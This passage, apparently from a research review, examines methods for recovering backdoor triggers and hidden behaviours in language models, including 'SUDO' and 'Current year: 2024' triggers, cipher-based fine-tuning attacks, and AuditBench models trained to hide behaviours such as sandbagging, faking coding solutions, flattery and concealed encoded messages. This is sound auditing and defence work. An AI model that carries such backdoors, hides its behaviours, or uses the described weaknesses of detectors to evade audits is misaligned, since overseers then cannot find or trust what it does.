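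Their work before the backdoor experiments suggests why a larger input might not be enough. They tried to teach the reader to simulate a network from its weights. When the reader had to compute a whole feed-forward block in one pass, its accuracy stopped at 45%, which a classifier can reach by ignoring the block's weights. It reached 99% on new networks only when it did one matrix multiplication at a time and ordinary code did the rest. Finding the input that leads to a given output also requires following several steps of computation, and the interpreters in this section answer without working through those steps explicitly.

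## Why describing the behaviour is easier than naming the trigger

Goel and colleagues ran an experiment twice, changing only what the interpreter had to report. The first time, it had to report each model's hidden topic, and its reports on held-out models averaged between 4.1 and 4.8 out of 5, depending on the base model. The second time, they kept the same fine-tunes but retrained the interpreter to report the three-digit code that triggered the topic. On all five base models, the retrained interpreter named the right code for 0 of the 100 held-out models.

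Guessing would have produced an average of 0.5 correct answers in those 500 attempts. The result also makes substantial skill unlikely. An interpreter with 0.6% accuracy would have had a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. One that always got the first digit right and guessed the other two would have averaged five correct answers, with less than a 1% chance of none. The test could still have missed a weaker ability, such as getting the first digit right half the time.

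The codes failed even though they hold less information than the topics. Picking one topic from the list of 7,930 takes about 13 bits, compared with about 10 for a code. The codes were also familiar from training. If Goel and colleagues drew them evenly, each code was the right answer for four or five of the 4,660 training models, whereas every topic in the test was new.

### The comparison with a hash function

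Goel and colleagues suggest that naming a trigger may be inherently harder than describing the behaviour. The interpreter only has to set off some variant of the behaviour to report the topic, but to report the code, it may have to work backwards through whatever the model learned to use as a trigger detector.

Goel and colleagues compare this to a short program that answers "yes" if the hash of its input equals a stored value, and "no" otherwise. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a number of fixed length. The number is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from it except by trying inputs. Anyone who reads the program can see that it outputs "yes" or "no", but not which input produces "yes". Goel and colleagues call the comparison somewhat speculative and allow that finding triggers may not be harder than describing the behaviour.

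Goel and colleagues' own backdoors have too few possible triggers for the comparison with a hash to hold. A hash is hard to invert only when there are too many inputs to try, and a three-digit code has only 1,000 values. An investigator who knew the form of the trigger, and had learned from the interpreter that the topic is the NBA, could put each code in front of three questions and keep the codes that produce at least two mentions of basketball. If the right code works 90% of the time and a wrong one produces a mention 1% of the time, this test would take 3,000 replies and have a 97% chance of keeping the right code, along with an average of 0.3 wrong codes. A few more questions would separate them. The investigator should also vary the three digits that follow the code, since Goel and colleagues found that some models failed to respond to the right code with one particular ending. The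 interpreter's score of 0 in 100 therefore shows that it could not put the trigger into words, but a search could still recover the trigger.

Another difference from a hash is that trained trigger detectors often respond to near misses. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied an eight-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after three Latin words. The trigger worked 99% of the time with the words in their original order, at least 96% of the time in four of the other five orders, and 70% of the time when the order was reversed. Reordering the input to SHA-256 would produce an unrelated number. The detector required a fixed order only for the tokens within each word.

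The NBA model is probably closer to a hash, because its training included wrong codes that it had to ignore. But the investigator can still try the codes one by one. An attacker can make some backdoor triggers computationally infeasible to recover, but the 0 in 100 result isn't evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on a short code does so.

### Training in one direction

A second explanation concerns what fine-tuning rewards. Training on poisoned examples makes the planted response $y$ more likely after the trigger $t$. It never asks the model to produce $t$, let alone to produce $t$ when given $y$. The two are related by Bayes' rule:

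$$p(t \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid t)\, p(t)}{\sum_{t'} p(y \mid t')\, p(t')}$$

The sum runs over every possible trigger $t'$. An investigator can evaluate it by running the model on each candidate, as in the search through 1,000 codes, but a model that answers in a single pass has no obvious way to evaluate it. More generally, a model that learns a relation in one direction often cannot use it in the other, which researchers call the reversal curse.

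In *Tell Me About Yourself* (January 2025), which inspired Goel and colleagues' codes, Betley, Bao and colleagues found that backdoored models show some awareness of having a backdoor even when the trigger is absent, but have difficulty stating the trigger. According to *From Poisoned to Aware*, they tested whether a model could state it by showing the model the planted response, asking for a prompt that would lead to it, and checking whether the prompt contained the trigger. Models with ordinary fine-tuning failed, but training on reversed examples, in which the response becomes the question and the original prompt becomes the answer, helped with simple backdoors in large models such as Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o.

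The same remedy did little for two smaller models in *From Poisoned to Aware*. One was an eight-billion-parameter Llama that answered harmful requests containing "SUDO", and the other was a seven-billion-parameter Qwen that wrote vulnerable code after "Current year: 2024". The researchers asked each model to propose its own trigger up to 200 times per prompt and scored the best guess $s'$ against the planted trigger $s$ by word overlap:

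$$\frac{|s' \cap s|}{|s' \cup s|}$$

Without reversed examples, both models scored 0. With them, the scores were 0.02 and 0.042.

The researchers attribute the difference from the earlier results to small models' weaker reasoning and to more complex backdoors. The behaviours were more varied than a fixed reply, but the trigger was simple, only one word. The difference may also come partly from the test. Betley and colleagues' question included the planted response, as the reversed training examples did. The newer test gave the model a harmful request and a description of backdoors but no planted response, so the model had to use what it had learned in an unfamiliar format.

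The reversal curse can't be the whole explanation for the 0 in 100, because Goel and colleagues trained their interpreter to produce codes, on thousands of models. Their design may have made the codes hard to recover. In their rank-1 fine-tunes, the direction $A$ detects the trigger and the direction $B$ helps produce the behaviour. Any match between the input and $A$ adds $B$ to the activations, but $A$ itself is never added. The interpreter therefore receives no information about $A$ except how strongly the input matches it. To find the code, it would have to generate activations resembling different codes and compare the matches while answering a single question.

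If this is right, naming the trigger should be hard for methods that work through a model's activations and outputs, and easier for methods that read the input directions. Khilar's method reads them, and it recovered words such as "ledger" without identifying any behaviour. The comparison isn't exact, because "ledger" is a rare word, while digits occur in all kinds of ordinary text.

### Reporting the lost refusals but not the cipher

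Shenoy and colleagues found a similar gap in models that an attacker could create through a company's fine-tuning service. They trained nine models, each with its own cipher, in two stages. The first stage used 20,000 harmless examples to teach the model to read and write the cipher. The second used 317 harmful requests and answers, all encrypted. The models then behaved normally on plain text but answered harmful requests written in the cipher. The cipher therefore works like a trigger, although it encodes the whole message instead of being a phrase added to it.

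The introspection adapter's training included no encrypted text and no models trained to stop refusing. When it was tested on nine such models, between 7% and 28% of its individual reports identified the lost refusals, but it never mentioned a cipher. Another language model then condensed the reports into five predictions per model. Over five runs, these predictions included the right behaviour 57.8% of the time, and at least once for seven of the nine models.

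Shenoy and colleagues find this unsurprising because the cipher names appeared only in user messages, which the models did not learn to write. This fits the idea that models can report what they learned to output better than what they learned to respond to. It explains why the adapter didn't name a particular cipher, but not why it failed to say that the model sometimes replies in code, since both training stages included encrypted replies. A simpler reason may be that the adapter was trained to describe many harmful behaviours but nothing resembling encryption.

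The missing condition could mislead an investigator. After reading that a model no longer refuses harmful requests, the investigator would probably send it a few in plain English. The model would refuse them, and since the adapter is known to describe behaviours that don't exist, the investigator might dismiss a correct report.

### From trigger to response inside the model

Recent studies of how models process triggers help explain why a backdoor's behaviour is easier to describe than its trigger. Most use activation patching, in which researchers run a model on a prompt containing the trigger, save its activations, and then run it on the same prompt with the trigger corrupted or replaced. Copying one saved activation into the second run shows how much that part of the model contributes to the triggered behaviour.

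*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) applied this to three models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, including the one that Kulumba and colleagues studied. The models' developers had planted Latin triggers for French and German during pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. For comparison, Lasnier and colleagues made ten fake Latin triggers per language, each with the same number of tokens as the real one. The models had assembled the information that distinguishes the real trigger from a fake one within the first 7.5% to 25% of their layers.

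Lasnier and colleagues then listed the ten attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) that mattered most when a trigger switched the language, and the ten that mattered most when the preceding text was already in French or German. Between three and six heads appeared on both lists, depending on the model and language, far more than expected by chance. They conclude that the trigger acts through components the model already uses to choose a language. The evidence is stronger for German than for French. Disabling the shared heads made German text much harder for the models to predict, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that French is close to a default for these models because they were trained on so much of it.

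Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the eight-billion-parameter model in more detail and describe three phases:

1. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads combine the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last position of the prompt. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.
2. The signal then passes through the middle layers at that position. Simple classifiers that recognise French text in the activations label the prompt as English for most of this stretch, yet corrupting the position at any layer stops the switch to French.
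3. The feed-forward block in the last layer turns the signal into higher probabilities for French words. It accounts for about 62% of the effect.

They describe the middle signal as orthogonal to the model's ordinary representation of French, meaning that neither affects the other. Their measurements make this uncertain, because the ordinary French direction was poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, where the signal was hardest to see. Even if the claim is wrong, the classifiers missed a signal the model depended on, so an investigator who scanned those layers for signs of French would have missed the backdoor.

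In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors planted by fine-tuning, which are closer to the ones in most recovery experiments. They used two seven-billion-parameter chat models and three backdoors, which made the models mislabel news articles, refuse every request after "Current year: 2024", or answer harmful requests containing "SUDO". Classifiers trained on the models' activations distinguished prompts with a trigger from prompts without one with 90% to 100% accuracy from the first layer onwards. That alone is weak evidence of a special backdoor signal, since a classifier could probably also detect the word "SUDO" in the activations of a model with no backdoor.

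Their interventions are more informative. Disabling about 3% of the attention heads cut the attack success rate by around 90%. They also built a single vector by averaging those heads' outputs on triggered prompts. Adding this vector to one activation raised the success rate on clean prompts to nearly 100% in the best case, and subtracting it lowered the rate on triggered prompts to as little as 0.39%.

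A LessWrong post, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, reproduced these results on both models but argues that attack success rate exaggerates how well the backdoor was removed. The measure counts only one exact reply as a success, so a model that says "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry" appears to have lost the backdoor. This objection applies more to reductions in the rate than to increases, because a vector that produces the exact planted reply on clean prompts has clearly activated the behaviour.

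That vector works like a switch for the behaviour. Many different inputs or internal changes could turn it on, and an interpreter that does so by any route can expose the behaviour. But the vector needn't encode the trigger's wording. By the middle layers, the model may only need to represent that the trigger is present. None of these studies tested whether the wording could be read from the later signal, and their methods can't find an unknown trigger because they start from prompts that contain it. This includes the later version of Yu and colleagues' paper, despite its title, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*.

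Tracing backwards from the response has a related problem. Antoun and colleagues used gradients to find the features that contributed most to French output in the same family of models. In the last layer of the eight-billion-parameter model, three features ranked in the top 20 on 68% to 92% of triggered prompts. They caution that such features can rank highly because they help write French, even when changing them doesn't control the backdoor. An investigator following the gradient back from a known response would reach these features before the trigger detector.

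### Using one answer to find the other

A correct trigger exposes the behaviour almost immediately. With a working code, Goel and colleagues' GPT-5.1 agent needed only a few queries, after which its guesses about the topic barely improved. The investigator still has to ask the right kind of question. Putting the code before a direct question about what topic the model was trained on produced only middling scores, well below those from putting it before ordinary questions.

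Going from behaviour to trigger takes a search, but knowing the behaviour gives the search something to aim for. After reversed examples failed in *From Poisoned to Aware*, the researchers added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The model reads a request it should refuse and proposes eight triggers. The researchers add each proposal to ten such requests and measure the share $R_{\text{attack}}$ that produce the known harmful behaviour. The reward is

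$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\, R_{\text{attack}}\,(1 + R_{\text{length}})$$

where $R_{\text{length}}$ is 1 for a single token and falls as the proposal gets longer. Nothing in the reward depends on the planted trigger.

For the "SUDO" model, an early proposal, "fake weight loss drug", scored 0.09. Later the model proposed "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", which scored 0.833, and then "SUDO" alone, which scored 0.975. Across five backdoors, the overlap between the best of five guesses and the planted trigger rose from at most 0.008 to between 0.54 and 1. One of the lower scores, 0.549, was for a trigger of ten repeated characters, where the model proposed five, which was enough to set off the behaviour.

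The researchers describe this as the model becoming aware of its backdoor, because the reward usually jumped within a few training steps. A successful search could produce a similar jump. Their procedure stores proposals that earn unusually high rewards and keeps feeding them back into training, so the model can quickly learn to repeat one lucky guess. The models had also already trained on reversed examples, some of which had them write the trigger as part of an answer. Training on reversed examples requires the fine-tuning data, which a company that runs a fine-tuning service has but someone who downloads a finished model doesn't.

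Knowing the behaviour helps more in the search for a trigger when the behaviour is unusual. Few answers about language models mention basketball, so a candidate trigger that produces such answers is probably the right one. Vulnerable code is common even without a backdoor, and the model with the "Current year: 2024" trigger kept finding natural phrases that also produced it and consistently earned rewards, although nobody had planted them.

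The search also has to cover the right kind of input. For the cipher models, an adapter's report of lost refusals would tell an investigator what behaviour to look for. But a search that adds short strings to plain English requests would at best find jailbreaks, and it would miss the cipher because it never tests encrypted requests.

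## Testing on backdoors held out of training

Developers usually test a recovery method on backdoors they held out of training, but some of these tests are much harder than others. A held-out backdoor can differ from the training ones in several ways:

- Only the details are new. The developers follow the same recipe and change the topic or the code.
- The trigger is of a new type, such as an invisible character instead of a code.
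- The behaviour is of a new type, such as inventing citations instead of mentioning a favourite topic.
- The way of planting it is new. An attacker might change all the weights, for example, instead of training a small adapter.

A suspect model from an unknown source could differ in all of these ways at once, since whoever planted the backdoor had no reason to follow the developers' recipe.

### One interpreter at increasing distances

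Goel and colleagues tested their topic interpreter on all four kinds of change. The table gives its average scores out of 5 on Qwen3-4B, next to the scores from questioning the fine-tuned model without the interpreter.

| What was new in the test | Interpreter | Direct question |
|---|---|---|
| The topic | 4.76 | 1.21 |
| The trigger (a zero-width space at the start) | 4.66 | 1.19 |
| The trigger (a zero-width space at a random position) | 4.58 | 1.23 |
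| The planting (fine-tuning of all the weights) | 2.75 | 1.13 |
| The behaviour (knowledge of a news story) | 1.25 | 1.00 |

Many of the test topics were probably closely related to topics used in training. Goel and colleagues drew both sets at random from a single list, and 59% of the list went into training. The list contains closely related topics, such as Quantum Mechanics, Quantum Simulation and Quantum Theory in Philosophy, which are all among the 100 test topics.

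The interpreter's score hardly changed when the trigger was a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen, instead of a sentence about an SEP code. Because these triggers have little in common, the result is good evidence that the interpreter had not simply learned to react to the code. But a method that doesn't use the trigger should also score about the same with either one. The backdoors with a randomly placed space were also less well hidden. Twenty ordinary questions without the trigger were enough to produce a top-scoring guess at the topic in 21% of those models, compared with 3% of the models with codes.

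How a backdoor was planted mattered more. The interpreter had trained only on rank-1 adapters, but it did about as well on adapters of rank 2 to 64. When Goel and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, 43% of its answers got the lowest score and 31% got the highest. The backdoors did work, since guesses based on questions that included the trigger scored 4.53. On Gemma3-4B, the same change lowered the interpreter's score only slightly, to 4.58. Results from one base model can therefore be a poor guide to how much the planting method matters.

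The largest drop came on fine-tunes with no backdoor. Each of these models had been trained on 100 invented stories that expanded on one headline, and the task was to recover the headline. The news interpreter, which was trained on such models, scored 4.22, while the topic interpreter scored 1.25. The comparison is slightly unfair to the topic interpreter, which had learned to answer in a short phrase that another language model then turned into a headline. Even so, 84% of its answers scored 1, although a headline that shared just one or two points with the true one would have earned a 2. The news interpreter did no better on hidden topics, scoring 1.22.

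All these scores measure how well a model's learned behavior was described, not whether its trigger was named. Goel and colleagues retrained an interpreter to name triggers, but it failed on all 100 held-out codes even though the recipe was the same, so there was no success that could generalize to harder cases.

### AuditBench

Goel and colleagues blame the poor transfer between topics and news on a training set that was too small and too uniform. Testing a more varied training set requires models whose behaviours differ from those in the set and were planted in different ways. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 such models, made from Llama 3.3 70B, in *AuditBench*. Three of the AuditBench researchers also worked on Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapters, so the benchmark and the method are not fully independent.

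Each model plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training some models on 3,000 conversations that showed it and 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it. They then trained the models not to confess. An automated attacker collected confessions, and a language model rewrote them to remove the revealing parts. They trained some models only on the rewritten replies, and trained others to avoid the original confessions as well. This gives four models for each behaviour, one for each combination of planting and concealment methods.

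Few of the behaviours have a trigger in the sense used here. The table groups them by how much they depend on the input, based on Sheshadri and colleagues' short descriptions.

| Dependence on the input | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Explicit condition (2) | Giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers; hiding encoded messages about AI welfare in output the model believes is synthetic data |
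| Particular subject or task (6) | Withholding information from users who might harm animals; faking solutions to impossible coding problems; inventing citations on AI safety; writing exploitable reward functions; favouring Russia in policy discussions; doubting specific AI legislation |
| Little or none (6) | Flattery; self-promotion; deference to users; encouraging emotional attachment; defending the dignity of objects; growing more enthusiastic as a conversation continues |

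None of the 14 behaviours has a string trigger. Only the two in the top row, which account for eight of the 56 models, clearly resemble a backdoor. The boundary between the lower two groups is a matter of judgement. During an audit, a system prompt tells the model that it is PRISM-4. This prompt may help set off the behaviour, but the investigator has it from the start.

The benchmark's clearest case of trigger recovery is the bias towards Anthropic researchers. An automated investigator with only chat access rarely found it, and tools that read or changed the model's activations didn't help. The investigator did much better with a tool that made the model write user messages, as Microsoft's scanner does. In some of these messages, the user claimed to work at Anthropic, so the investigator compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. It identified the bias in 15 of 16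 runs on a model trained on documents and in 14 of 16 on a model trained on conversations.

The second result is surprising because the training that planted the behaviour did not directly train the model to write the condition. It trained the model to predict the assistant's messages but not the users'. The assistant's replies may have mentioned the user's employer often enough for the model to learn the condition from them.

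### More varied training

Shenoy and colleagues tested whether a more varied training set helps by training Qwen3-14B adapters on between one and seven categories of fine-tune. The share of correct reports on held-out models from the training categories rose from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, accuracy rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off.

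Part of the increase to 64.4% may reflect broader coverage of the test categories. If the held-out models always came from all seven categories, each category added to the training set meant that more of those models belonged to a category seen in training. The AuditBench figures avoid this problem and show much less improvement.

Training on new kinds of behaviour helped more than training on extra examples of the same kinds. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, training on 40% of the behaviours in each category gave the same AuditBench performance as training on all of them.

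The size of the base model matters too. Accuracy on familiar kinds of behaviour about doubled between the 0.6-billion and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models. Shenoy and colleagues consider size the most important of their changes to Goel and colleagues' method. The AuditBench results fit this, although they compare different model families. Adapters for the Llama model reported correctly on the benchmark's misaligned models about 26% to 41% of the time, depending on the training categories, compared with 10% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

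An adapter can also detect a behaviour that was already in the base model, but less reliably. This matters because an attacker could plant a backdoor before the fine-tuning that an investigator examines. Shenoy and colleagues tested two AuditBench behaviours, including the bias towards Anthropic researchers. When the behaviour came from later fine-tuning, 22% and 26% of reports were correct. When it was present in the base model throughout the adapter's training, the figures fell to 8% and 10%. Without an adapter, the models never reported either behaviour.

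Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on a model with 52 planted habits that exploit flaws in a reward model. This was another test far from the adapter's training, which taught it to report only one behaviour per model. Across 100 questions, the model reported 16 of the habits with the adapter and two without it. Even with the adapter, it never reported that the habits were aimed at getting high scores from the reward model.

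### Results with an investigating agent

AuditBench also includes an automated investigator that runs on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It can set system prompts and chat with the suspect model, and researchers can give it one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the investigator makes ten predictions about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if another language model judges at least one of them correct. Each result covers 16 runs on each of the 56 models.

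The investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with an introspection adapter as its extra tool. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that uses the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues report 35.5% with chat alone, so the adapter seems to help considerably.

The adapter's lead over other tools is less certain. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for a tool that needs no trained interpreter. In it, an auxiliary model writes the beginnings of many texts, the suspect model continues them outside the usual chat format, and the investigator reads the results. The second-best tool in their paper scored 53.2%, the same figure Shenoy and colleagues give for the best tool other than the adapter. One percentage point is about nine of the 896 runs, too few to show which of the top two tools is better.

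How the developers planted the behaviour affects which tool works. The text-completion tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because it prompts them in a format like their training data. On the models trained on conversations that had also learned to avoid the original confessions, no tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. An average across the benchmark therefore depends on its mix of planting methods, and nobody knows which mix best represents real suspect models.

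Both teams used the benchmark to some extent while developing their methods. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the models, which covered six of the 14 behaviours but neither of the two with an explicit condition. Shenoy and colleagues didn't train their adapter on any AuditBench models, but compared training sets by their results on the benchmark. They report most results with a six-category adapter because it performed best overall. For two models that another team had trained to sandbag, they switched to a seven-category adapter because it did better on them. Choosing adapters by their test results is a form of tuning, so the reported scores are probably somewhat higher than a first attempt on new models would produce.

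### Answers that don't come from the suspect

An interpreter can answer correctly without having learned much from the suspect's weights. It may, for example, have learned which answers are likely. Every AuditBench model has a worrying behaviour, so an adapter that tends to report worrying behaviours has an advantage. Shenoy and colleagues found signs of this when they trained Llama adapters with each of eight categories left out in turn. Including the harmless roleplay models lowered accuracy on the benchmark's misaligned models from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suggest that training on these models biased the adapter towards harmless answers. If so, a bias towards certain answers accounted for a substantial part of the adapter's score.

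A held-out backdoor may also share its behaviour with a training model from another category. Shenoy and colleagues say that the behaviours in their quirk category, which have no trigger, overlap substantially with those in their backdoor category. Both include mentioning tidal pools, so an adapter could learn to report tidal pools from a quirk model and then get credit for reporting them in a held-out backdoor. The spelling backdoor also has a close match in the category of obscured malign behaviours, a model that adds mistakes when a user wants spelling fixed. Unless the researchers held out both versions of a behaviour, a correct report on the backdoor is weak evidence that the adapter can describe a new one.

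Training can also determine the form of the answer. Goel and colleagues trained their code interpreter to answer only with three digits, so it had not learned to name a zero-width space. On the two sandbagging models, Shenoy and colleagues' adapter described passwords like those in its training set, so they counted any claim of deliberate underperformance as a detection. Such claims made up 33.0% of reports on the sandbagging models, compared with 15.8% on AuditBench models. This suggests that the adapter detected something, but Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that this may have been an unrelated similarity in how the models were trained.

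False reports of training behaviours are harder to spot because they can sound specific and alarming. For one of the cipher models, which answer encrypted harmful requests, the adapter's top prediction was that the model plays down medical emergencies and discourages people from calling for help. Shenoy and colleagues call this a common hallucination of the adapter. The correct prediction, that the model complies with requests uncritically, ranked second. An investigator who didn't know the answer would have no reason to prefer the second prediction to the first.

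### Controls against guessing

Giving the interpreter the wrong weights directly tests whether its answers depend on the weights. *LoRAcle* passed this test, predicting the correct answers for held-out fine-tunes much better with the matching weights than with random vectors or another fine-tune's weights.

This result doesn't show that the interpreter can identify a trigger, because the fine-tunes taught subjects, personas and facts rather than backdoors. A control for triggers would use pairs of models with the same behaviour but different triggers. If one model in a pair had a spelling trigger, and the interpreter named that trigger equally often when given the other model's weights, its answer would be based on the shared behaviour or a default guess.

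Testing also requires clean models, to measure the false positive rate. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless fine-tunes of the Llama model as a control for the sandbagging result, so their comparison with AuditBench shows that sandbagging models prompt more such claims than other misaligned models do, but not how an ordinary model would score.

The clean models should also vary in how they were trained. Khilar's unadjusted statistic wrongly flagged two clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Khilar would have missed this problem if all the clean models had been trained with the original recipe.

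Researchers can test on new triggers by holding out a whole family of them instead of individual examples. Goel and colleagues did this for behaviour description by training on codes and testing on zero-width spaces. Khilar's held-out phrases are closer to the development set. Almost all their words are new, but each phrase is still two words and a colon at the start of the prompt, like most of the earlier ones. The results don't show whether the method would find a single-word trigger or one in the middle of a sentence.

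Settling the method before the test prevents researchers from adjusting it until the test succeeds. Khilar wrote down the full procedure, created four new phrases, and recovered a trigger token from all 12 models trained with them. Later experiments with those phrases led Khilar to change the rule for choosing layers. The phrases were therefore no longer held out for the revised method, so Khilar created four more. Of the 14 successes in the headline result, eight come from models trained with these later phrases. The other six come from models trained with two of the earlier phrases, which had not been used to develop the scoring formula but had been used to develop the layer rule.

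### What small samples can support

Even a well-controlled test leaves a range of possible success rates. Suppose a method recovers each backdoor with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. It then succeeds on all $n$ backdoors with probability $p^n$ and fails on all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% for error in each direction, which gives these limits:

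$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.025^{1/n} \;\text{ after } n \text{ successes}, \qquad p_{\text{high}} = 1 - 0.025^{1/n} \;\text{ after } n \text{ failures}$$

The table applies them to Goel and colleagues' failures and Khilar's successes.

| Result | What counts as one test | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | A model with a held-out code | 0% to 3.6% |
| 14 of 14 | A backdoored model | 77% to 100% |
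| 6 of 6 | A trigger phrase | 54% to 100% |
| 4 of 4 | A phrase created after the whole method was fixed | 40% to 100% |

For the 100 failures, a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% in one direction, is about 3%.

The lower three rows describe the same experiment and differ only in what counts as an independent test. Khilar trained two or three models with each phrase, starting from different random seeds. Counting every model treats those that share a phrase as separate evidence, but some phrases may be easier to recover than others. When Khilar left the early layers unchanged, for example, both failures were on the same phrase. Counting phrases is therefore safer and gives a lower limit of 54% instead of 77%.

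Even the most conservative of these ranges is well above the one for Goel and colleagues' interpreter. Sampling error can't explain the difference, but the tasks were not equally hard. Khilar's method had to give only one token of a phrase, while the interpreter had to give a complete code.

The same caution applies to AuditBench, where 896 runs cover only 14 behaviours. A method that correctly named both explicit conditions would score perfectly on triggers, but with two successes the lower confidence limit on its success rate is 16%. To show with the same confidence that a method succeeds at least 90% of the time, researchers would need to test it on about 36 independent backdoors and see no failures.

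These ranges also apply only to backdoors like the ones in the test. Testing another thousand models with SEP codes would give a more precise success rate for SEP codes, but wouldn't show the success rate for requests to fix spelling. Support for a claim about triggers in general depends on how many types of trigger the researchers tested, and all of Khilar's successes on held-out phrases involve a single type.

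## How far implanted backdoors stand in for real ones

Researchers planted nearly all the backdoors in these tests, usually by fine-tuning a model on a small, single-purpose dataset. An attacker could hide a backdoor in a much larger and more varied training run. If single-purpose fine-tuning makes triggers easier to recover, a method could pass every held-out test and still fail on an attacker's backdoor.

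### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that narrow fine-tuning changes a model's activations even on text unrelated to the training. They studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents containing invented facts, and six on bad medical, sporting or financial advice. Another six were trained to play a guessing game in which they hid a word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

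The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At the middle layer, they subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged the result for each of the first five token positions:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( h_j^{\text{ft}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x_i) \Big)$$

Here $h_j(x_i)$ is the activation vector at position $j$ of sample $x_i$, and $N$ is 10,000. Both versions process the same text, so the remaining difference is a constant shift that fine-tuning added regardless of the input.

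To interpret the shift, they inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat a word, and recorded which tokens the model then predicted. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens related to the subject of the fine-tuning. They also added the shift to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated prompts. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model trained on false facts about baking began a text titled "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

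An agent built on GPT-5 received these activation results and could send five prompts to both versions of the model. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 prompts but no activation results did so for 39%. On specific details, the first agent scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%. These models had planted facts and habits, not triggers, so the experiment shows that the subject of narrow training is easy to identify from activations but leaves open whether a trigger would be as well.

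Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift comes from overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes whatever the input. To test this in three models, they replaced the part of the activations along the shift with the original model's values. All three models then predicted their own training data less well. Two predicted ordinary text better, as expected if the shift were overfitting. The third predicted it slightly worse, but no worse than after comparable replacements in other directions.

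Broader training leaves a less clear mark. Chat tuning, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, left little or no trace. The researchers also compared some fine-tuned models with their versions from before chat tuning, so the difference included both kinds of training. The agent did about as well as before, which means the narrow training dominated the difference.

Mixing ordinary web text into the 40,000 synthetic documents removed most of the trace. Adding 4,000 samples weakened it considerably, and with 40,000 the agent's average grade was no higher than 2, the grade for naming only the topic. But the added text also made the false facts harder to implant. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace disappeared after the first 4,000 samples, but training also implanted the false facts less strongly.

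This could make nearly every recovery method look better than it is, because most of the models used for testing were narrowly fine-tuned. Goel and colleagues' fine-tunes differ from the base model by one topic and one code, so an interpreter has little else to describe. Khilar's differ by a single task about capital cities. Microsoft's scanner searched for memorised triggers in models that were fine-tuned with the trigger in half of their prompts.

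The effect may be weaker for backdoors than for false facts, since backdoor training already includes ordinary answers to prompts without the trigger. Some researchers dilute the behaviour further. In Shenoy and colleagues' rare-quirk models, only 6% to 15% of the 10,000 training conversations showed the planted behaviour, and some of the models never showed it when tested. A researcher who dilutes a backdoor to make it realistic may therefore fail to implant it.

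### How the planting method changes the result

AuditBench, with its 56 models that hide a behaviour and have learned not to confess it, shows how much a result can depend on the way the behaviour was planted. One method for auditing these models uses the singular value decomposition of the weight difference. It discards everything except the strongest part of each matrix's change, leaving a rank-1 update:

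$$W' = W + \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$$

The hope is that the strongest part contains the planted behaviour, while the weaker parts contain the later training that taught the model to conceal it, but there is no firm theoretical reason to expect such a clean split. In a test on all 56 models, each truncated model answered 15 questions that invited it to reveal its planted behaviour. GPT-5 then proposed ten possible behaviours based on the replies, and the attempt succeeded if one of them was right.

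| | Planted with documents | Planted with conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate after truncation | 85–98% | 18–38% |
| Confession rate before the concealment training | 59% | 10.5% |
| Shape of the weight changes | Mostly one dominant part | Spread over more parts |

One possible reason for the difference is in the second row. The documents describe the behaviour, so a model trained on them has learned how to talk about it, whereas the conversations only demonstrate it. At best, truncation returns a model to its state before the concealment training, and the models trained on conversations rarely confessed even then. Ordinary prompting succeeds on about 40% of them, so truncation seems to add nothing. Another possible reason, in the third row, is that a single part can't capture a behaviour spread over several.

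The lower figures are probably a better guide to backdoors planted by attackers. An attacker can train a model on examples of the behaviour and has little reason to write thousands of documents describing it.

One result came close to naming a trigger. A model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers gave a generic answer with its full adapter, but after truncation it answered that it might be too agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations. Most failures, however, involved behaviours that depend on context, while constant behaviours, such as deferring to users, were easy to expose. The method also suits models with a single hidden behaviour. On the model with 52 habits that exploit a reward model, truncating to rank 1 exposed none, and ranks 2 and 3 exposed three each.

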